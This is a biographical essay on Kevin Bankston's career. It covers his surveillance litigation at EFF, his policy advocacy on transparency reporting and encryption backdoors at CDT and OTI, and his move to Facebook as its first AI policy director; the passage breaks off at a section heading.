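# Kevin Bankston: a career from surveillance litigation to AI governance

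## How did Kevin Bankston become a surveillance litigator, and what did he argue in court?

Kevin Bankston is an American lawyer who has spent most of his career on civil liberties and technology. He worked at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in 2001–02. From 2003 to early 2012 he was at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco, where he sued over government surveillance. In February 2012 he joined the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an internet policy nonprofit in Washington. He then moved to the Open Technology Institute (OTI), part of the think tank New America, where he campaigned for surveillance transparency and strong encryption. He was OTI's policy director by January 2014 and its director by 2015. In 2019 he joined Facebook, now Meta, and became its first AI policy director. He returned to CDT in 2023 as senior advisor on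 AI governance. According to Georgetown Law, he also teaches a course there on generative AI, free speech and copyright.

Bankston started out in free speech law. He took a BA at the University of Texas at Austin and finished a law degree at the University of Southern California in 2001. He then went to the ACLU's national office in New York as a Justice William J. Brennan First Amendment Fellow and litigated free speech cases about the internet. He turned to surveillance in his next fellowship, at EFF, which *Kevin Bankston*, a biography from the Washington think tank ITIF, dates to 2003–05. There he studied how the surveillance that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 was affecting online privacy and free expression. He stayed on as a staff attorney, later a senior one, and criticised companies such as Facebook as well as the government. He had just spent two years studying surveillance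 when the *New York Times* revealed in December 2005 that the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, had been intercepting communications without judges' approval.

### Searches, warrants and secrets

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from carrying out unreasonable searches and seizures. In practice, officers usually need a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause, meaning good reason to think the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The amendment dates from 1791 and covers "persons, houses, papers, and effects", so judges have had to work out what counts as a search when officers don't physically enter or open anything. Since the 1960s, their main test has been whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

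Someone who suspects the government of secretly breaking this rule has a hard time getting a court to decide whether it did. A plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete personal injury, and the target of a secret wiretap can rarely show one. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, a judge-made rule, to withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. If the case cannot proceed without that evidence, the judge dismisses it.

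Bankston represented telephone customers against AT&T and the NSA. He also appeared as a friend of the court in a case about mobile phone records. People with no stake of their own in a case can file a friend-of-the-court (or amicus) brief, and judges sometimes let them argue in person.

### Hepting v. AT&T

EFF filed *Hepting v. AT&T* on 31 January 2006 on behalf of the company's customers. New America's staff biography, *Kevin Bankston*, lists him as a lead counsel in this suit and in the later one against the NSA.

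The main evidence came from Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician. Klein said AT&T was routing copies of internet traffic into a secret room in San Francisco that the NSA controlled. EFF's lawyers argued that AT&T had violated federal privacy statutes and the Fourth Amendment by handing over its customers' communications. The Fourth Amendment binds the government, not private companies, so the plaintiffs had to argue that AT&T had acted as the government's instrument.

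The government was not a defendant, but it quickly intervened and asked the court to dismiss the case on state secrets grounds. Judge Vaughn Walker refused on 20 July 2006, reasoning that the government and AT&T had already said so much publicly that the subject of the suit was no longer secret. By then customers had filed more than 50 similar suits against telephone companies, and EFF became co-lead counsel for the combined litigation.

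The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the government's appeal in August 2007 but had not ruled when Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act in July 2008. The act gave telephone companies retroactive immunity. The judge would have to dismiss the case if the attorney general certified to the court, in secret if necessary, that a company had not taken part, that its help was lawful, or that the president had authorised the programme. The ACLU (2008), whose Illinois legal director was co-counsel, predicted in August 2008 that the attorney general's certification alone would end the case.

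The certification arrived in September 2008. On 2 December, according to the ACLU's *Hepting v. AT&T*, lawyers from both groups returned to Walker's court to argue that the immunity law was unconstitutional, but he dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of other suits in June 2009. Cindy Cohn, EFF's legal director, argued the appeal in August 2011. According to EFF's summary, she contended that the immunity violated the separation of powers and the customers' right to due process. The Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity that December. In October 2012, some months after Bankston had left EFF, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and no court had decided whether AT&T's conduct was legal.

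### Jewel v. NSA

Congress had shielded the companies but not the government, so EFF sued the government. It filed *Jewel v. NSA* on 18 September 2008 on behalf of five AT&T customers. The suit named the NSA and other agencies, and it also named officials personally, including President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney. The facts were the same as in *Hepting*. The plaintiffs challenged the bulk collection of telephone records and internet metadata (who contacts whom, and when) and the copying of traffic from the internet's main cables.

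According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, Bankston filed the October 2008 motion that brought the case before Walker, who already knew the facts from *Hepting*. In August 2009 he filed a brief opposing the Bush-era officials' attempt to delay answering the complaint, and that December he filed a sealed declaration on the preservation of evidence.

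EFF's lawyers based their argument on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on spying for intelligence purposes inside the United States. FISA lets people sue over illegal surveillance, and section 1806(f) sets out how a judge can examine sensitive evidence in private and decide whether the surveillance was lawful. The lawyers argued that Congress had thereby replaced the state secrets privilege in such cases, because a procedure for handling secret evidence would be pointless if the government could stop the case by saying that the evidence was secret. The government, by then under President Barack Obama, answered that it was immune from suit, that section 1806(f) did not apply, and that the case would expose state secrets under any procedure.

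Walker dismissed the case on a different ground in January 2010. He ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had only a "generalized grievance" shared with the public at large. Oddly, by that reasoning, the government can be sued for illegally tapping one person's phone but not for tapping everyone's.

Bankston argued the appeal before three Ninth Circuit judges in Seattle on 31 August 2011, the same afternoon that Cohn argued *Hepting*. By its own summary, EFF argued that the number of victims should not affect any one victim's claim, because each plaintiff was injured when their own messages and records went to the government. The government's lawyers did little to defend Walker's reasoning and returned to the state secrets privilege. According to JURIST's *Rights groups urge US appeals court to preserve suit over warrantless surveillance* (2011), EFF replied that the government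 had not shown any need for the privilege, and that FISA overrode it anyway.

This hearing appears in *Citizenfour*, Laura Poitras's Oscar-winning 2014 documentary about Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who leaked the agency's documents in 2013. Georgetown Law's biography of Bankston says only that the film features his arguments against warrantless wiretapping. EFF identifies the footage as the 2011 argument in *Jewel* and describes a Justice Department lawyer trying to persuade sceptical judges to leave the matter to the other branches of government.

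In a preliminary win for the plaintiffs, the Ninth Circuit held on 29 December 2011 that they had standing and sent the case back to the district court to consider the state secrets question. *Ninth Circuit Upholds Telecom Immunity for Warrantless Wiretapping* (Rozenshtein, 2011) reported that the telecom companies kept their immunity but the suit against the government could go ahead. On 31 January 2012, Cohn notified the court that Bankston was withdrawing from the case.

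The case continued for ten years after his involvement ended. In July 2013, just after the first Snowden leaks, the new trial judge, Jeffrey White, accepted EFF's reading of FISA and rejected the state secrets defence, but dismissed some of the statutory claims. In February 2015 White ruled for the government on the tapping of internet cables. He held that the plaintiffs had not proved enough about how the programme worked to establish standing, and that the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. In 2016 he let EFF demand evidence from the NSA, by EFF's account the first time any party had done so in a case about the agency's warrantless surveillance, but EFF got almost nothing new. EFF then filed a declaration from Snowden to authenticate a leaked NSA report. White dismissed the remaining claims in April 2019, the Ninth Circuit affirmed in August 2021, and the Supreme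 Court refused to take the case on 13 June 2022.

The plaintiffs had standing in 2011 but not in 2021 because they needed more proof as the case progressed. At the start of a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Bankston only had to show that they described a real injury. Later, the plaintiffs needed admissible evidence that the NSA had intercepted their own messages, which the government was entitled to withhold. EFF, which was on the losing side, concluded that mass surveillance had become essentially unreviewable in American courts. White did examine classified material in private before he ruled, but it is hard to see what an ordinary customer could have brought to court that these five did not. In March 2022, the Supreme Court also rejected the argument from FISA in *FBI v. Fazaga*, a case about the surveillance of Muslims in California. It held unanimously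 that section 1806(f) does not displace the state secrets privilege.

### Where a phone has been

Bankston's other major appeal at EFF arose from a drug-trafficking case in Pittsburgh. Federal agents wanted a phone company's records of which towers one phone had used, because the suspects kept changing cars and homes. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the government can get such records with a warrant or a special court order. The order is easier to obtain because prosecutors need only offer specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing investigation. Prosecutors applied for the order, but in February 2008 Magistrate Judge Lisa Pupo Lenihan turned them down and insisted on probable cause. As the ACLU noted, every magistrate judge in the district joined her opinion. A district judge affirmed in two pages, and the government appealed to the Third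 Circuit in Philadelphia.

Nobody notifies the phone's owner of an application like this, so friends of the court opposed the government instead. EFF filed a brief with the ACLU, its Pennsylvania branch and CDT. On 12 February 2010 Bankston argued alongside Susan Freiwald, a law professor at the University of San Francisco who had filed her own brief. (The Third Circuit's *Matter Of The Application Of The United States Of America* (2010) lists both as having argued.) According to EFF's announcement, they asked the court to read the privacy statutes together with the Fourth Amendment and require probable cause before the government could collect anyone's location records.

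They got about half of what they wanted. The statute says a judge's order "shall issue only if" the government meets the lower standard, and the two sides disagreed about the words "only if". The Justice Department argued that a judge must sign once prosecutors have met that standard. On 7 September 2010, the Third Circuit ruled that it is only a minimum and that a judge may ask for more, including a warrant. The court also rejected the argument that customers give up their privacy by voluntarily sharing their location with a phone company. But it held that Lenihan had gone too far in treating a warrant as always necessary, so it vacated her decision and sent the case back for fuller fact-finding. The ABA Journal's *3rd Circuit Gives Judges Discretion to Demand Warrants for Cell Phone Tracking* reported that the court also said magistrates should use the warrant option "sparingly". The court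 did not decide what the Fourth Amendment itself requires.

Bankston and Freiwald, who had argued on the same side, read the result differently. Bankston told the Associated Press (2010) that lower courts now had the tools to require a warrant and avoid unconstitutional tracking. Freiwald complained that judges were still avoiding the Fourth Amendment question whenever new technology came up. Her position was stronger as a matter of constitutional law, because a protection that each magistrate may grant or withhold is weak. The decision still had some effect. EFF reported that Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge in Houston, relied on it that October when he refused a similar request, and the full Third Circuit later declined to reconsider the decision.

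### The price of following someone

Bankston was already interested in how easy tracking had become. In an interview about the Third Circuit case, which the ACLU quoted, he recalled a Sprint manager admitting that the company had built a web portal for police to locate phones and that they had used it eight million times in a year. Police could not have physically watched people on that scale.

The Supreme Court took up the same problem in *United States v. Jones*, a Washington case in which the police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. EFF had filed a friend-of-the-court brief before the case reached the Court. In January 2012 all nine justices agreed that the police had carried out a search. The majority relied on the physical act of attaching the device. Five justices, in separate opinions, thought that the long monitoring itself invaded a reasonable expectation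 of privacy, but they did not say how long monitoring could last before it did so. Justice Samuel Alito observed that the best protection of privacy had once been practical, because following someone for weeks cost too much.

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, set out to put numbers on Alito's point. Ashkan Soltani was an independent privacy researcher, and the *Yale Law Journal* published the essay online in January 2014. They counted the costs of each investigation (agents' time at $50 an hour, vehicle running costs, service fees) and left out the purchase of equipment. These are some of their figures for 28 days, or 672 hours, of continuous tracking:

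| Method | What it takes | Total cost | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pursuit by car | Five agents in five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| Radio beeper on the suspect's car | Two agents following in one car, plus fitting and removal | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS device | Fitting and removal, plus a monthly fee | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from Sprint | A monthly charge | $30 | $0.04 |

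GPS tracking costs about 36 cents an hour over four weeks. Two agents, at $50 an hour each, spend an hour fitting the device and another hour removing it, which costs $200. The service fee brings the total to $240, spread over 672 hours. The five-car team needs five agents at $50 each and five cars at about $5 each for every one of those hours. That comes to about $275 an hour, or about 770 times as much.

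From this Bankston and Soltani derived a rule of thumb. If a new technique makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Fourth Amendment applies. The rule fits the precedents. In the 1980s the Supreme Court allowed police to follow beepers on public roads, and a beeper makes a five-car pursuit only about 2.6 times cheaper. GPS is nearly 300 times cheaper than a beeper over four weeks. They also calculated that the FBI, which had 3,000 GPS devices in use at the time of *Jones*, would have needed 15,000 agents to assign five to each target, more than the 13,785 it had in all.

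The obvious objection is that the rule penalizes the police for being efficient. The Supreme Court had dismissed a similar complaint in one of the beeper cases, saying it had never equated efficiency with unconstitutionality. Bankston and Soltani replied that they objected only to sudden jumps in police power without new legal limits to match, not to better policing. That is a fair answer in principle, but the rule still depends heavily on its threshold of ten, which they admitted was somewhat arbitrary. For one day of tracking instead of 28, a beeper costs $2,720 and GPS $240, a ratio of about 11, so police need a warrant. With one more agent-hour of installation time for each, the ratio drops to about 9.6 and they don't. A suspect's constitutional rights should probably not depend on how quickly an agent can install a tracker. The rule also requires no warrant, at least on public streets,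 for the "Stingray", a device that imitates a phone tower to locate nearby handsets, because agents still have to drive it around at $105 an hour. Bankston and Soltani accepted that result and offered cost as one factor among several for judges to weigh.

The Supreme Court ruled on phone records in *Carpenter v. United States* in June 2018. Investigators had used the same kind of order as in the Pittsburgh case to obtain months of tower records on Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect. The justices held, five to four, that collecting seven days or more of such records is a Fourth Amendment search, for which the government generally needs a warrant. This requirement applied nationwide and replaced the discretion the Third Circuit had given each magistrate. The argument about voluntary sharing failed again. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that phone tracking was much cheaper than older methods,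 but he set no cost threshold and rested the decision mainly on how much the records reveal about a person's life. He left open whether police need a warrant for less than a week of records, while the ten-times rule would have required one for a single day. On the central point, Bankston got the ruling he had sought in Philadelphia eight years before. By then he was running OTI, and Nathan Wessler of the ACLU argued the case.

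## What did he work for as a policy advocate in Washington from 2012 to 2019?

After moving to Washington in February 2012, Bankston stopped suing the government and instead tried to persuade it by organising joint letters, testifying to Congress and writing reports. He spent about two years at CDT as senior counsel and director of its Free Expression Project, then became policy director of OTI. He still had that title when he testified to a House subcommittee on 29 April 2015, and by mid-June he was OTI's director.

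Unlike the plaintiffs in *Jewel*, a policy advocate does not have to prove a personal injury, and he can ask for things no court would order, such as a law making the government publish how many people it watches. But he needs allies, and Bankston's most powerful allies were internet companies, including Facebook, which he had criticised while at EFF.

### Counting secret orders

The Snowden leaks of June 2013 revealed that the NSA was compelling companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft to hand over the communications of foreign targets. The companies wanted to show how many demands they received. Google had published transparency reports, regular counts of government demands for user data, since 2010, and others had followed. Those reports covered ordinary law enforcement demands, but the Justice Department maintained that FISA's secrecy rules barred similar counts of intelligence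 orders. It negotiated exceptions one company at a time. That June it let Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Yahoo each publish a single number combining all law enforcement and national security demands. Google could report its National Security Letters (FBI demands for records issued without a judge's approval) only in wide ranges, such as 0 to 999 for 2012.

CDT organized a July 2013 letter to Congress from dozens of companies and more than fifty nonprofits and trade associations. They asked Congress to let companies publish the number of demands they received under each surveillance law, the number of people affected, and the kind of information the government wanted. They also wanted the government to publish the same figures. Meanwhile, several companies petitioned the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that approves FISA orders, and CDT filed a friend-of-the-court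 brief supporting them.

Senator Al Franken put much of this into the Surveillance Transparency Act, and Bankston testified in favour of it on 13 November 2013. In his written testimony, *Statement of Kevin S. Bankston* (2013), he explained why the government's proposed figures would mislead. The Director of National Intelligence had offered to publish how many individuals the agencies "targeted". For 2012 that would have meant about 300 people under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the NSA was using to collect the phone records of nearly everyone in the country. If companies published figures too, outsiders could spot such a gap and demand an explanation. But the bill permitted companies to report without requiring it, so this check was limited.

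Bankston also argued that the companies already had the right to publish totals of the FISA demands they received. FISA's secrecy provisions use essentially the same words as the criminal wiretap law, and companies had published totals of law enforcement demands for years without objection. He said that if FISA did forbid publishing totals, it violated the First Amendment. He accepted that a company must not tip off a particular target.

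The government had told the surveillance court that detailed counts would show adversaries which services it was watching and which it was not. Bankston pointed to the official reports on criminal wiretaps, which break the orders down by county and type of crime. No one had shown that these reports had ever alerted a suspect. His argument is convincing for large services, since no Gmail user can learn anything about himself from Google's total. It is weaker for a service with a few hundred users, where a rise from zero orders to three might alarm someone who is being watched. He did concede that if Congress insisted on rounding the counts, it could require this where the numbers were very small.

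He objected to two ways of blurring the figures, which he called "fuzzing" (rounding them or giving ranges) and "lumping" (adding together demands made under different laws). He thought lumping was worse, because a total that mixes wiretaps with requests for records cannot show whether the government is overusing either power. He compared it to asking a doctor to diagnose a patient's shadow. If Congress insisted on some blurring, he preferred a separate range for each law.

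The bill would also have required the government to estimate how many Americans' data it had collected. According to Next TV's *Franken Promotes Surveillance Bill At Hill Hearing*, Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, called this difficult if not impossible. Bankston had anticipated the objection in his written testimony. He wrote that the government had already used random sampling to give the surveillance court a similar rough estimate, and that the NSA employed more mathematicians than anyone else in the world.

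Congress did not pass Franken's bill, but Bankston got something close to his fallback position when it included company reporting in the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015. Companies no longer had to bargain with the Justice Department, but they could report numbers only in ranges. They could give separate figures for National Security Letters, FISA orders for content and other FISA orders in bands of 500 or 1,000, or one combined total in narrower bands of 100 or 250.

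### Putting a price on surveillance

Bankston had also told the senators that distrust of American companies could cost the cloud computing industry billions of dollars. At OTI he helped turn this argument into a long report, *Surveillance Costs* (Kehl, Bankston and colleagues, 2014), whose lead author was Danielle Kehl, an OTI policy analyst. It described four kinds of damage from the NSA's programmes: lost sales, foreign proposals to keep data within national borders, lost diplomatic credibility, and weaker internet security. The evidence came from forecasts, surveys and company statements, not from an economic model built for the report. Politico's *Leahy's new USA Freedom Act* noted on the day of publication that much of the report synthesised earlier research.

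The best-known figure came from ITIF, which estimated in August 2013 that American cloud providers could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. The low figure corresponds to losing about 10 percent of their foreign market to competitors and the high figure to losing about 20 percent, so the result depends almost entirely on the percentage chosen. James Staten of Forrester Research put the possible loss at $180 billion, but he also counted American customers who would avoid American providers and foreign providers who would lose business because their own governments spy. His figure is therefore not an estimate of what the NSA cost American companies, although Bankston had presented it to the Senate as a higher estimate of the same damage.

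Some of the evidence from individual companies was more solid. Servint, a web host in Virginia, said its share of international clients had fallen from about 60 percent to 30 percent in a year. Cisco's orders from China fell 18 percent, though its chief executive hesitated to blame the NSA for the whole drop, and Chinese buyers had distrusted the American government before the leaks. In a survey by NTT Communications, 88 percent of 1,000 business decision-makers said they were changing how they bought cloud services. But NTT sells cloud services, and people who tell pollsters they will change suppliers often don't.

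Kehl and colleagues admitted that it was too early to tell which losses outside cloud computing would last, and that many customers would find it too expensive to leave American suppliers. They weighed the costs of surveillance against its benefits, for which they saw little evidence. A federal oversight board had found no case in which the bulk phone records programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The board judged the surveillance of foreign targets valuable, but Kehl and colleagues discounted that judgment because the board gave no details. They made a good case that surveillance had commercial costs, but not for any particular estimate of the total.

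### The Clipper Chip

Commercial arguments had already helped to defeat one government plan for access to private communications. In *Doomed to Repeat History?*, Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) recounted the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s as a warning to officials who wanted to try again. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments had the best methods largely to themselves until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how people who had never met could communicate securely. By the early 1990s, companies and private citizens were using strong encryption, which worried the NSA and the police.

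In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper Chip, a microchip that would scramble telephone calls but contain an encryption backdoor, a built-in way for the authorities to gain access. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, the government would keep a copy of each chip's unique key, split between the Commerce and Treasury departments so that neither could listen alone. During a call, the chip would also send data that officials could use to find the right key. Investigators with legal authority to tap the line would obtain both halves, join them and decode the conversation.

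Hardly anyone outside the government wanted the chip. Only two of 320 public comments were favourable, and 80 percent of Americans in a CNN/*Time* poll opposed it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could bypass the special field and still use the encryption without giving the government access. The Clinton administration then proposed to have certified third parties hold the keys. It also restricted exports of strong encryption, which the United States classed as a munition until 1996, so many companies sold weaker versions abroad. By the end of 1999 the administration had abandoned key escrow and lifted almost all the export limits.

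Kehl and colleagues credited a broad alliance of activists, technologists, companies and politicians from both parties. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a scholarly study of the same events, however, concludes that the decisive factor was industry's argument that key escrow would hold back American technology companies' growth abroad. If that is right, Bankston was wise to keep talking about lost sales as well as civil liberties.

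The history is less useful as technical evidence. An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, argued that opponents of government access dwell on past mistakes that have nothing to do with modern proposals. For example, the flaw Blaze found let users evade police monitoring, which made Clipper useless for surveillance, but it did not let criminals listen to anyone's calls.

### Locked phones

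The argument resumed in September 2014, when Apple and Google announced that their new software would encrypt a phone's contents by default, with keys that only the user had. James Comey, the FBI director, warned that investigators were "going dark". He also worried about end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company carrying a message from reading it.

The case for access is easy to understand. Police with a warrant can search almost anything, and a warrant for a murder suspect's phone is of little use if officers cannot open it. Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, thought that phones should be open to searches under a warrant, as even a bank's safe-deposit boxes had always been.

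Bankston answered at the House hearing in April 2015. In his written testimony, *Statement of Kevin S. Bankston* (2015), he gave ten reasons against requiring backdoors, and the most important was security. Any method that lets the government in gives attackers something to steal or hijack. In 2005 unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions built into a Greek mobile network to spy on its users. In February 2015 the *Guardian* reported that British intelligence had stolen encryption keys from Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards. Bankston wrote that every technical expert who had spoken publicly since September thought a secure backdoor impossible. His examples support only the weaker claim that backdoors are dangerous. Companies already guard some extremely valuable keys, such as those that authenticate software updates, but a backdoor adds another such key, and police would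 need to use it often.

He also argued that a mandate would fail, because criminals could download free encryption software written anywhere in the world. This fits badly with his argument for default encryption, which he praised because more than a third of phone owners didn't turn on even the simplest protection. Many criminals are presumably just as careless, so a backdoor in ordinary phones would catch them.

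To show that police rarely needed such access, Bankston cited the courts' wiretap figures. In 2013, police encountered encryption in 41 of 3,576 wiretaps and failed to get past it in nine, or about 0.25 percent of all wiretaps. In 2014, they failed in four of 3,554. But these figures count intercepted conversations, and Apple and Google had encrypted data stored on phones. Investigators may also not apply for wiretaps they expect to be useless. Prosecutors had a more relevant figure, the 74 phones that one office had failed to get into over nine months. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *Another Salvo in the Second Crypto War (of Words)*, replied that the office handled about 100,000 cases a year, and that nobody had said how many of the 74 locked phones had let a criminal go free. Both points are fair, though the 74 phones could matter a great deal if many belonged to murder suspects.

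Bankston's constitutional argument was stronger. A warrant permits the police to search but does not guarantee they will find anything, and the law has never banned unbreakable locks. He connected this with his earlier work on the falling cost of surveillance. Courts had responded to cheap tracking by strengthening legal protections, and he saw encryption as a technical way to restore the same balance. He also warned that the United States could hardly object to China's demands for encryption keys if it made similar demands itself. According to BuzzFeed News' *Lawmakers Challenge FBI On Surveillance Backdoors, Encryption*, he told the hearing that the ultimate question was what would prevent more crime, not what would make some investigations easier.

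In July 2015 he replied to Comey in Just Security with *It's Time to End the "Debate" on Encryption Backdoors*. He conceded that encryption would frustrate some investigations, but said the country had settled the matter in the 1990s and Comey should admit he had lost. He also counted a majority of the House on his side, which overstated the vote he had in mind. In June 2014 the House voted 293 to 123 to stop the NSA and CIA from spending money to obtain backdoors. The measure did not concern police with warrants, and Congress left it out of the final spending bill.

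### What he proposed instead

In *Ending The Endless Crypto Debate*, Bankston (2017) proposed three ways to help the police adapt to encryption and admitted that each would annoy some of his allies.

He first proposed that Congress regulate government hacking. Agents can sometimes get into a phone through a flaw in its software, as they did with an iPhone in the San Bernardino terrorism case. Bankston wanted a law modelled on the wiretap statute, and suggested that Congress also consider rules on when agencies may keep a flaw secret and when they must report it so that it can be fixed. Some privacy advocates feared that such a law would legitimise hacking. He replied that the government had been hacking for nearly twenty years and would not stop.

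This is in some tension with his case against backdoors, since a flaw that the FBI keeps secret also leaves everyone else's phone open to attack. But the flaw already exists and the manufacturer may find and fix it, whereas a mandated backdoor has to stay. Hacking is also slow and expensive, as Comey complained. Bankston accepted this, and answered that the police need enough information to do their job, not access to everything.

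He also wanted more money and expertise for investigators. The FBI had only 39 people working on the problem, 11 of them agents, with a budget of $31 million. He preferred that the government develop its own hacking tools rather than buy them from contractors, who might also sell them to repressive regimes.

Bankston also wanted technology companies to tell police and the public about all the data they held, including kinds they did not usually hand over. Some companies and privacy advocates disagreed because they thought it dangerous to give police such a complete list. Bankston had often said that investigators were in a "golden age of surveillance" and didn't need backdoors, and he now thought it disingenuous to say so while hiding what data was available. He also hoped disclosure would make companies answer for how much they collected, though he was not certain this benefit would outweigh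 the harm to privacy.

His last proposal dealt with evidence stored abroad. A British detective investigating a local murder might wait six to twelve months for a suspect's emails if an American company held them, and would have to meet American legal standards to get them. The two governments were discussing a deal to let British authorities go directly to the companies. Bankston disliked the draft but thought some solution was urgent, because frustrated governments might otherwise require companies to store data locally or weaken their encryption. He insisted that any deal forbid Britain from requiring either. Without that ban, he argued, the United States would weaken its existing safeguards and American companies could still face demands for backdoors.

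## Why did a critic of Facebook join the company, and what did he do there?

Bankston had publicly criticised Facebook for nearly ten years before he joined the company. In December 2009, when Facebook moved its 350 million users to new privacy settings, he reviewed the changes on EFF's blog. He liked a new menu that let users choose who saw each post, but objected that the tool guiding them through the switch preselected "everyone" as the audience for their posts, even if they had previously shared only with friends and networks.

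He was angriest about a new category called "publicly available information", which covered each user's name, picture, city, gender, networks, fan pages and list of friends. Users had been able to hide much of this. Facebook also removed the option that kept their data away from apps their friends installed. Bankston thought that exposing even a list of friends could be dangerous, and cited an MIT study that had used such lists to predict who was gay.

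Facebook said its critics were wrong and that time would prove the change "a giant step forward", according to The Independent. Early figures supported Bankston's worry about the defaults. *Facebook Privacy Changes Break the Law, Privacy Groups Tell FTC* reported that 220 million people had used the tool and about half had kept the more public settings, though some may have wanted them. EFF did not sign the privacy groups' complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, but Bankston said EFF had similar concerns. Facebook partly backed down in May 2010, and EFF called the new settings "pretty good, though more is needed".

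By 2018 he was also worried about competition. That March, news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of people through an app their Facebook friends had used. This gave Facebook a good reason to restrict what users could export, but the restrictions also made it harder to leave. In New America's *How We Can 'Free' Our Facebook Friends* (2018), Bankston complained that departing users could download all their own posts but only the names of their friends, which were little help in finding them on another network. He was somewhat skeptical of the company's privacy argument, since Facebook had grown by importing contacts from services such as Gmail.

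He wanted Facebook to adopt common technical standards and to stop barring apps on its platform from copying its main features. He also wanted users to be able to take their friends' contact details with them if the friends agreed, or at least a unique identifier for each friend. This is in tension with his 2009 complaint about apps collecting people's data through their friends, though requiring consent mostly resolves the conflict. His suggestion of hashing (scrambling) the identifiers is a weaker safeguard, because anyone who can list the possible identifiers can hash them all and look for matches.

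Facebook published a shorter version on its own site that August. According to an editor's note to Bankston's *How Should Facebook and Other Companies Protect Privacy While Letting People Share* (2018), the company had since joined the Data Transfer Project, as he had asked. He disclosed in both versions that New America received money from Facebook. The same month, Bankston, Null and Schulman raised the subject with the FTC in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* (2018).

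### Science fiction and AI policy

Bankston first worked on AI through science fiction. He wrote a long piece for Slate on how designers and policymakers were using the genre (Boing Boing, 2017). In November 2018 OTI and Arizona State University launched AI Policy Futures, a one-year project that he directed with Ed Finn, the founder of the university's Center for Science and the Imagination.

They started from the idea that people still think about AI through old stories such as *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*. According to New America's *Arizona State University and OTI Launch "AI Policy Futures"* (2018), they planned to classify the AIs in books, films and games, bring novelists together with technical and policy experts, and publish new stories and essays. Finn said that people who kept looking over their shoulders for killer robots would not decide what future they wanted. That seems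 overstated, since people can do both, and how to keep control of powerful machines is itself a policy question. Bankston wanted the project to imagine dark futures to avoid as well as better ones to work towards.

He left for Facebook before the planned year was up, but he remained interested in how science fiction influences technology. Georgetown Law says he studies the subject as a fellow of the Arizona centre. The centre also lists him on *The Applied Sci-Fi Project*, which brings writers together with futurists, scholars and technologists.

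### Why he went

Bankston announced his move to Facebook on 23 April 2019 in an open letter, New America's *Passing the Torch to OTI's Next Generation* (2019). He wrote that he was joining because he had been a critic. He said he believed in what the company was building and thought its culture was changing. He would not make excuses for its past privacy mistakes, but he thought he could help it make better decisions. He also asked his old allies to keep pressuring the company from outside.

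Bankston spoke more freely about the job after he left than he had as a new employee. In an interview with the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which Bryant reported in *After Meta, Bankston furthers 'responsible AI development' with CDT*, he said that Facebook in 2019 was a leader in developing AI but not in showing that it developed AI responsibly. He found the job too fascinating to turn down because it let him work on both the products and the company's dealings with governments and outside experts.

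He also trusted his future boss, Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, whom he had come to know while working as an advocate. He expected Sherman to back him when he argued for something unpopular inside the company, and never to make him publicly defend a position he didn't hold. Bankston added that he had not always agreed with Meta's choices, before, during or after his time there. Choosing a job based on trust in his boss was sensible, but it made his influence depend heavily on one executive.

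### How people took it

Facebook had hired three other privacy advocates in the preceding months: Nathan White of Access Now, Nate Cardozo of EFF and Robyn Greene, Bankston's colleague at OTI. Schneier (2019), in *Facebook's New Privacy Hires*, vouched for those three and hoped they would continue their good work inside the company. Even so, Bankston's move surprised the privacy blogger Dissent (2019), who posted the news in *Kevin Bankston Will Become Facebook's New Director of Privacy Policy in June* and said their jaw was still dropped.

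A *Washington Post* article, republished by NDTV, reported doubts about the hiring. Alex Howard, a government transparency advocate, said that Facebook was short of trust and could gain some by hiring people who were trusted. He noted that Bankston would not be among the top executives, and that a cynic might say the company was removing its best-known critics from the privacy debate. Bankston declined to be interviewed for the article. Ashkan Soltani, who had written with Bankston about the cost of police tracking, wondered how much the new hires could achieve in such a top-down company. He also questioned the timing, because a day earlier Facebook had named Jennifer Newstead, who had helped shape the Patriot Act, as its general counsel.

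Others were more hopeful. Jen King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, thought the recruits saw a company that badly needed to change and wanted to be there at the start. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, said Bankston could be "a powerful agent of change". Sherman said Facebook wanted people who would look at its products critically. At the time, Facebook was negotiating with the FTC over Cambridge Analytica, and that July it agreed to pay $5 billion.

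News reports and later biographies give Bankston different titles because he was hired as a privacy policy director and later became Facebook's first AI policy director. Eggerton, in *OTI's Bankston Joins Facebook*, called him the company's new director of privacy policy, which sounds as if he led the whole field there, but Bankston's letter and the announcement from New America (2019) both say "a Director of Privacy Policy". According to the letter, his job also included growing a team to build privacy and responsibility into AI and machine learning. That work evidently became the AI policy team he is credited with founding.

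### Pillars and product reviews

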